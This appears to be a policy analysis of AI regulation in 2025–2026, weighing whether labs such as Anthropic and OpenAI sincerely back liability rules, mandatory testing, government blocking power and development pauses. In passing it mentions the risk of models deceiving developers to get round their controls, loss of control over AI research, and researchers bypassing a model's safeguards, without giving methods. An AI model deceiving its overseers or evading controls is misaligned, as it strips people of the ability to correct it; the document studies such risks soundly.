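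The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in autumn 2025, would widen liability by treating AI systems as products and letting victims sue under federal law. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley said parents could sue the maker of a defective toy car and asked why AI should be treated differently. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. To win a design claim, victims would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, which may be hard for anyone outside the lab.

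Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft with similar aims on 18 March 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Two days later, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended nearly the opposite, that Congress stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This could protect a lab from potentially enormous damages if its model helped a terrorist to build a weapon. The White House also wanted states to keep enforcing their general laws against developers, so it is unclear how the plan would affect ordinary negligence suits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the plan.

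The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would change developers' liability much less. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation of its reporting and auditing rules but leave generally applicable state laws in place, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The full text, also from Trahan's office, gives licensed auditors much stronger protection, which does not extend to developers. If a model the auditors have assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue them only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct. Auditors might refuse to assess the most dangerous models without this protection, but it also removes one of their reasons to be thorough.

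Courts may decide some of these questions first. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed to lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies over the suicides of two teenagers, which could establish whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly caused harm. But when companies settle out of court, as some have with bereaved families, judges don't rule on the legal question.

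### The Illinois liability shield

In April 2026 an Illinois Senate subcommittee heard several proposals on AI liability (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). One bill would make companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information causes physical or financial harm, and another would define AI as a product. A software trade group replied that AI changes too quickly for product law, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

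A third bill, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. Critical harms were those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. They also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

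The shield could have protected a lab that negligently released a model able to help with a biological weapon, as long as its negligence did not amount to recklessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called this approach "pretty indefensible" in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that the law doesn't typically consider a company's state of mind when it engages in highly dangerous activities.

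OpenAI supported the bill, which Cutinello describes as the company's own initiative. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour. In written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards and had been silent about the liability clause.

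Some evidence supports this account. In August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 contained a similar provision. Lawyers sometimes also call such a provision a safe harbour, but on its own it spares a company duplicate paperwork and doesn't stop victims from suing.

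However, the liability clause was hard to overlook. Developers had to publish safety protocols and transparency reports only if they wanted the liability shield, so without the shield the bill would have contained almost nothing. OpenAI's first position therefore fits the claim that labs resist liability, and its reversal shows at least that it no longer wanted to defend the shield in public. The bill never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

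Anthropic's alternative ultimately did little to widen liability. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which Munis describes as making developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That bill developed into SB 315, which requires independent audits and which both companies endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July over fierce opposition from the rest of the technology lobby, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. MultiState lists this Illinois law among the three that give victims no right to sue.

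### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Anthropic's policy framework for governments is mostly about testing and oversight, but it also covers liability. Anthropic (2026) proposes that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also proposes that any federal law overriding state rules should be narrow and preserve victims' claims under state statutes and common law. Common law is the set of rules, including most of negligence law, that judges have developed through their decisions.

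This is a real concession, because a lab could pass every required test, publish every report and still lose a lawsuit, and states could still pass stricter liability laws. The framework's other proposals might also help victims win. It would require developers to publish regular risk reports and let independent evaluators publish their disagreements. If an evaluator had warned that a model's safeguards were inadequate, a victim could use the warning as evidence that the lab knew of the danger.

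But the framework would create no new liability to victims. It proposes civil penalties, sought by a government agency, that would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would not be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. It does not propose strict liability, a federal right to sue, or a requirement that developers carry enough insurance to compensate victims. It would preserve existing claims, but these are of little use to victims who can't win them, and the framework would not make negligence easier to prove. After a biological attack, for example, a court might blame only the attacker, or find that the attacker could have carried it out without the model.

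### Are labs and their shareholders quieter about liability?

Anthropic has asked the government to tighten chip controls, which bind its competitors, in several specific ways, but on liability it has mostly defended existing law. OpenAI's record on liability is weaker still, since it supported a bill that would have limited liability and later disowned that part. This is the pattern critics predict, at least for the companies, but self-interest is not the only plausible explanation.

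Another possible explanation is that negligence law already exists, whereas export controls need continual government action. A company content with current law would therefore have little to campaign for on liability. This explains only part of the difference, because it is still uncertain how well negligence law works for AI.

People who fear an AI catastrophe may care more about preventing it than about compensation. The damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed everything a lab owns, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Supporters of liability reply that the threat of having to pay damages makes companies more careful long before a disaster. That works only if a company expects to be able to pay and its managers take small risks of ruin seriously.

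Advocates who wanted to pass a law also had a good political reason to leave liability out, because California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 but signed a successor that relied on disclosure.

In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe and opposed much of the enforcement before one. By 2026 it was proposing strong enforcement in advance and no new liability afterwards. This change doesn't fit a simple wish to avoid liability. Anthropic may have decided, as models became more capable, that waiting for harm was too dangerous. A less generous explanation is that it resisted state supervision in 2024 because supervision was the more immediate burden, while damages for a catastrophe still seemed remote.

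There is much less evidence about individual shareholders, and the employees' letter is evidence against the critics' view. It shows that some people with lab shares will back a rule that binds their own firm, but not how common such people are. Thousands of others didn't sign, but that is little evidence of their views, because many may never have seen the letter.

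## Mandatory testing and government power to block a model

Testing rules apply before a model causes harm, unlike liability, which makes a lab pay afterward. The mild versions require a lab to publish its safety plans and test results. The strongest let a government keep a finished model off the market, which could cost the lab far more than a fine. Anthropic has publicly supported both kinds of rule. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the company objected.

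### Three state transparency laws

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold as in the vetoed SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

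Three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature. Anthropic supported it. In an October 2025 statement for Anthropic, Amodei said the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption to protect startups. In July 2025 the bill still required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

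New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered any developer that spent more than $100 million on computation for training, whatever its revenue. It also barred a lab from releasing a model if the lab's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with wording nearly identical to SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and a new state office will write detailed rules.

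Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that the state House passed the bill unanimously and that five senators voted against it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, 2025 version | New York RAISE, final | Illinois SB 315 |
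|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Developers that spend over $100m on training computation | As in California | As in California |
| Ban on releasing a model the lab finds too dangerous | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

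The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit, from 2028, by an outside firm with no financial interest in the lab. Large developers must also pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme and tell the state who owns them. A private company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, but a public company only those with at least 50%.

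### What the laws cost a lab that already published its plans

These laws added little paperwork for Anthropic. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. It also lets a lab meet the reporting duty with a system card, the document labs commonly publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. New York requires identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a lab can presumably reuse what it wrote for California. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* called the New York copy "largely redundant" for this reason.

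The fines are also small for a large lab. In October 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, or about $1 million every 75 minutes.

The laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. California's attorney general can seek a fine when a large lab breaks its own framework, so SB 53 places the strictest duties on the labs that promised the most. But each lab writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Labs that had published less before the law had more new work to do, so SB 53 may have cost Anthropic slightly less than it cost some competitors. The amounts are too small to matter much to a shareholder.

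California's duty to report incidents is limited. If someone steals a model's weights, the lab must tell the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. A lab must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes a little too far when it describes the result as "an exercise in post-disaster documentation".

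An outside audit burdens a lab more, because the auditors see unredacted documents and the lab must publish the audit report. Anthropic and OpenAI still backed the Illinois bill, which most of the technology lobby opposed. New York once had a similar requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says negotiators quietly removed it after heavy pressure from industry.

### The dispute over lobbying on RAISE

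Much of the money spent against RAISE came from outside the leading independent labs. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. Transformer found that it also spent over $100,000 on online advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

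Anthropic's role is disputed. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expressed "some concerns" about the bill in June 2025. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and warned that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies" because the state might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. He wanted state bills to deal narrowly with transparency, and would have preferred one national rule.

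Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, publicly called parts of this misleading. He said the bill would cover only companies that spent more than $100 million on training computation, and that courts typically reserve the largest fines for severe violations. Some safety advocates accused Clark of lying and Anthropic of working to weaken strong bills while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation.

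Clark's warning was literally true of a few companies. The original RAISE Act would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has no revenue but is thought to be doing large training runs. Still, Bores had reason to complain, because few people who hear about risks to smaller companies would picture one that spends $100 million on computation.

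Bores blamed other opponents more. In October 2025 he said he had given early drafts to the top AI companies the bill affected and that some groups had offered "very substantive engagement". He complained about groups that gave no feedback and then paid for a campaign to kill the bill, and he singled out Californian venture capital groups.

Clark argued for sparing smaller companies, which is evidence against a plan by Anthropic to use RAISE to burden them. If Anthropic had such a plan, it should have welcomed a rule that reached labs with no revenue. But the original bill would also have exposed Anthropic to a release ban and fines of up to $30 million, and concern for small companies would have been a convenient argument for a large one that wanted to avoid those provisions.

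Lobbying may not fully explain why the bill became weaker. Transformer heard that Hochul's changes went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, was asking for. Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported the recent state transparency laws. That could be true of the final RAISE Act even if Anthropic had disliked the original bill.

### Whom Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover

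By mid-2026 Anthropic was asking for much more than transparency. Its Advanced AI Framework, published that June, is aimed mainly at the US federal government and covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI-automated research that could make the other three worse.

A developer would be covered only if it develops models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. It would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

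The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so the money thresholds would probably do most of the work of sparing small companies. Some invented developers show how the two sets of rules differ:

| Developer | Full duties under SB 53? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $10bn of AI revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Research lab: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $2bn spent on AI research | No | Yes |
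| Startup: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $100m of AI revenue, $600m spent on AI research | No | No |
| Mid-sized company: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $600m of AI revenue | No | Yes |
| Retailer: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $50bn of revenue but none from AI, $400m spent on AI research | Yes | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all be covered, and so would a well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold anything. SB 53 mostly exempts such newcomers. The startup in the third row would not be covered, even though its model took 20 times the threshold amount of computation and might be dangerous. Anthropic suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities, as the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls.

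### Outside evaluation and penalties

Within six months of the law's passing, each covered developer would have to start regularly hiring at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. A developer might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

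Evaluators could be independent of the developer, with no financial interest in it. Anthropic suggests that they might also disclose their funding and any shares they own, and be paid from a common industry fund. These measures address the same conflict of interest that critics see in donors with lab shares. Disclosing funding matters too, because a rule about shares alone would miss a nonprofit evaluator that owned none but depended on grants from Anthropic's employees.

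Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident is stricter than California's. A developer would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. Developers would also have to certify each year that they were following their safety frameworks, and could face a civil penalty for a material misrepresentation.

Penalties for skipping evaluations or hiding incidents would grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, though Anthropic doesn't propose a percentage. At 1%, a lab with $7 billion of revenue would pay $70 million, and the smallest covered company might pay $5 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. Google's penalty would be especially large relative to its AI business, because its worldwide revenue includes search advertising. The rule could therefore burden a competitor more than Anthropic, but only if Google broke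 the law.

### How a government could block a model

Anthropic says there should be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It offers several designs and doesn't commit to one. In the main option, an agency would examine the published documents and the outside reviews, and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
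- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

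Anthropic also lists three possible safeguards against abuse of this power. The first would require the agency to sue and persuade a court, although it could get temporary restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent. The second would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the danger. The third would require equal treatment of models with similar abilities and a fast way to challenge a decision in court.

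The choice of safeguards matters a great deal to a shareholder. A government that adopted all of them could not block a model that its own experts thought dangerous if the outside evaluator, whom the developer had perhaps chosen, disagreed, while without any safeguards a few officials could shut down a lab's main product on their own judgement. Anthropic wrote "block or deter", so a law with fines but no power to stop a release would arguably fit its wording. Its support for the general idea is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than support for a particular bill with a strong blocking power would be.

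If Anthropic had the most dangerous model, a government power to block models would bind it at least as much as most competitors, because regulators would probably examine that model first. Anthropic could realistically have been in that position in June 2026, two months after it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A demanding standard could therefore delay a less prepared competitor for longer than it delayed Anthropic.

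### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one firm in it, gets the government to regulate in its interests, much as Stigler described. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and said this was damaging startups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

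Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 applied only to the largest AI companies, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This answers part of the charge, since a company that sells to startups wants them to prosper. But it may also prefer that none of them train a model good enough to compete with its own.

When the new framework launched, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Sacks made that accusation again in August 2026, along with the investor Gavin Baker, according to Fortune (2026).

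Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on its content. In a post reproduced by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power more widely, and that courts, though they may seem elitist, protect vulnerable people much better than mobs do.

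The thresholds are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to overload startups with paperwork. A typical startup spends far less than $1 billion a year on research, and the duties would apply to Anthropic itself. Startups could still be harmed indirectly if the rules reduced the supply of open-weight models they build on.

Companies just above the threshold have a better reason to complain. Suppose that reports, evaluations and security cost each covered developer $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million from AI, but less than 0.3% for one earning $7 billion. A company earning $490 million would also have reason to turn down a contract that took it over the threshold, unless the contract brought in more than $20 million of profit. Peltzman's point about fixed costs therefore applies to Anthropic's framework, even though the framework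 exempts the smallest companies.

OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest US competitors, are so large that a fixed cost would hardly matter to them, and they would probably face delays and fines similar to Anthropic's. The framework might therefore protect Anthropic somewhat from mid-sized companies and well-funded newcomers, but it would do little to protect it from OpenAI and Google.

Sacks thinks Anthropic promotes too much regulation, while the safety advocates who criticised it over RAISE think it resists any that would really bind. Anthropic might support rules it already follows and oppose those that would change its behaviour, which could explain both complaints. Its record in 2025 fits this explanation quite well. The 2026 framework fits less well, because no lab then had a general legal duty to let outsiders publish criticism of its risk reports, or to withhold a model when a regulator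 objected.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

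The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, and it is unclear whether it wanted the government to act. But the case shows that a large shareholder may do things that reduce the value of its own stake.

The government never published the order, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that it existed (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export control law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting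 Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeats the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argues that this directive didn't follow a proper process. Its complaints closely match the safeguards in the framework.

| Anthropic's complaint about the order | Related safeguard in its framework |
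|---|---|
| The letter gave no details of the security concern | The agency may act only on listed violations |
| Other available models could do the same things | Equal standards for models with equal abilities |
| The process was not statutory, transparent, fair or clear | The agency must go to court, or the developer can challenge its decision there quickly |

Anthropic had called for a blocking power before the order, so it didn't adopt that position to win back its models. But it had proposed the safeguards only as options. Under a law without them, an agency might have been able to issue much the same order if it could cite one of the four violations.

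With all of them in place, the government probably couldn't have used the Amazon report alone to keep the models off the market. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly. The agency would have needed an evaluator to find a significant risk of catastrophe, or a fault in the evaluation or reporting. If the danger seemed imminent, the agency might have obtained a temporary restriction, which would have lapsed unless a court upheld it.

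Anthropic's factual case looks fairly strong. It later tested several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. CyberScoop, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, agrees that the abilities in the Amazon report were not at the cutting edge. But a lab will nearly always think its own model is safe enough to sell, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to want Fable 5 back. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Amodei reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

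Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added a new safeguard, which also increases the number of harmless coding requests flagged by mistake. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

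OpenAI faced similar pressure that month and limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that the process wasn't "quite" optimal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the agency that stopped Fable also let companies sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

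When Anthropic announced the models' return, it still called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. It had just lost more than two weeks of sales of its best model while preparing to go public, so some shareholders might have preferred it to stop calling for regulation. But the order also gave them a selfish reason to want a law. A statute based on the framework had looked like a new restriction on Anthropic before 12 June, but afterwards one with strong safeguards might have protected the company from another sudden shutdown. Anthropic's support for a blocking power before the order is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support afterwards.

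## Proposals to slow or pause AI development

Critics expect donors with lab shares to neglect pauses as well as liability. A pause would stop or slow work on all new models above some level, so it could cost a leading lab far more than an order blocking one finished model. Yet in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and by September the heads of several leading labs had publicly agreed that development should slow. Some kinds of pause would let a leading lab keep its lead, so whether this support counts against the critics depends on which kind these people favour.

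### How a pause changes a lab's position

Suppose a leading US lab is three months ahead of its closest US competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the leading lab stops work for six months, every lab that keeps going gains six months on it.

| Who pauses for six months | Leader's position against the US competitor | Leader's position against the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab alone | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |
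| All US labs | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| All labs everywhere | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

A pause by a single lab binds that lab and none of its competitors. A US-wide pause preserves the ranking of US labs but helps Chinese labs. An international pause preserves the ranking of all labs, and if it lasts six months, the leading lab can sell the best model for six months longer than it otherwise would.

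Some critics suspect that leading labs want a pause to keep their lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. A lab in that position can support itself on revenue from its existing models, and a general slowdown would also reduce what it spends on training new ones.

Anthropic's share price depends heavily on future growth. If a pause delayed all of a lab's profits by a year, it would cut their present value by about 9%, at a discount rate of 10%. A founder with $21 billion of shares would lose about $1.9 billion. The founder would break even if the pause also raised the lab's later profits by 10%, for example by lifting its eventual market share from 30% to 33%. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the lab would keep selling its current models, but shareholders in a leading lab could still easily lose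 from a general pause.

A shareholder's incentives also depend on the design of the pause. A freeze would stop every lab where it is, while a government ceiling on model capability would let labs below it keep working until they reached it. With a ceiling at the leader's current level, the US competitor in the example would catch up in three months. A shareholder in the leading lab who cared only about money would much prefer the freeze, so support for a ceiling would be better evidence of sincerity.

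### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results.

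The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a third party able to verify that every lab was complying.

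The letter eventually had 1,324 signatures. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which compares the signatures from three companies with their staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
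| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed, but Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", and Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a very different position from his chief scientist. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that he attacked rival labs that same day for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our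 values".

### What a signature cost

The letter is not strong evidence against the critics, even though most of the signatories probably own shares in their company, because they risked very little by signing. The letter committed nobody to a delay, and about four fifths of the people in Trask's count worked for the two labs that endorsed it.

The employees who supported California's SB 1047 in 2024 took a greater risk than the 2026 signatories, because they backed a specific bill and some of them contradicted their employers. The Meta signatories disagreed with their chief executive in 2026, but most of the value of Meta's shares comes from advertising, and the signatories whose wealth depended most on AI had their employer's approval.

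The wording also made the letter easy to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, welcomed the letter but called it "softpedaling". He wanted the signatories to say that society might need to stop before automated AI research got out of control. Mowshowitz replied that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He is probably right, so the signatures are limited evidence of support for a pause. Someone who strongly opposed a pause could sign the letter and expect years of negotiation before anything happened to their shares.

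Some of the 76 personal comments published with the letter went much further. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Such a ban could destroy much of the value of OpenAI's shares, so saying this in public is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing the letter. Giving money to groups that campaign for a pause would be even stronger evidence.

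The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky made a blunter objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to an ordinary engineer, who can quit but can't stop the company. It is more reasonable when applied to Anthropic's founders, who run a company that once promised to stop under certain conditions.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises to delay a highly capable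 model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

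Neither promise would make Anthropic give up its position to a less careful competitor, because the first lapses when its lead runs out and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic thus kept the promises that would disadvantage it least against competitors and dropped the one that could have disadvantaged it most. The critics would predict this of a company protecting its shareholders.

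Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful labs stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful labs could no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed ambiguous tests and an "anti-regulatory political climate". For example, its biology tests could no longer show that a model's risk was low, but couldn't show that it was high either.

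Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller defence. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large indirect stake in the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) argues that labs should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A burdensome rule that achieves little, he says, can distract safety staff, encourage people to follow its letter rather than its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety work. He favours measures that don't slow companies down, partly because governments find it easier to require what labs already do.

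The state transparency laws are evidence for his last point, since they mostly made existing practice compulsory. But this approach can't easily lead to a pause, because a pause works by slowing companies down. If shareholders funded only the measures Karnofsky's approach favours, they would neglect pauses, as the critics expect, even if they sincerely wanted to reduce risk.

Karnofsky also describes how the old commitment affected people inside Anthropic. It was widely understood to require defences against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, which the company's leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no plausible way to build those defences in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model was that capable could have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not. He doesn't think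 Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky, an insider who defends the company, reports that the burden of a rule put pressure on its judgements of danger, which is useful evidence about how financial interest might work. His answer was to remove the automatic penalty so that staff could describe risks more honestly. A critic could reply that using outside evaluators would have reduced the problem without removing the promise.

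Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned in it that it might do so if other labs made no similar commitments. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that a developer is cautious only because of what it does, so a lab that speeds up to match a careless competitor is no longer the cautious one.

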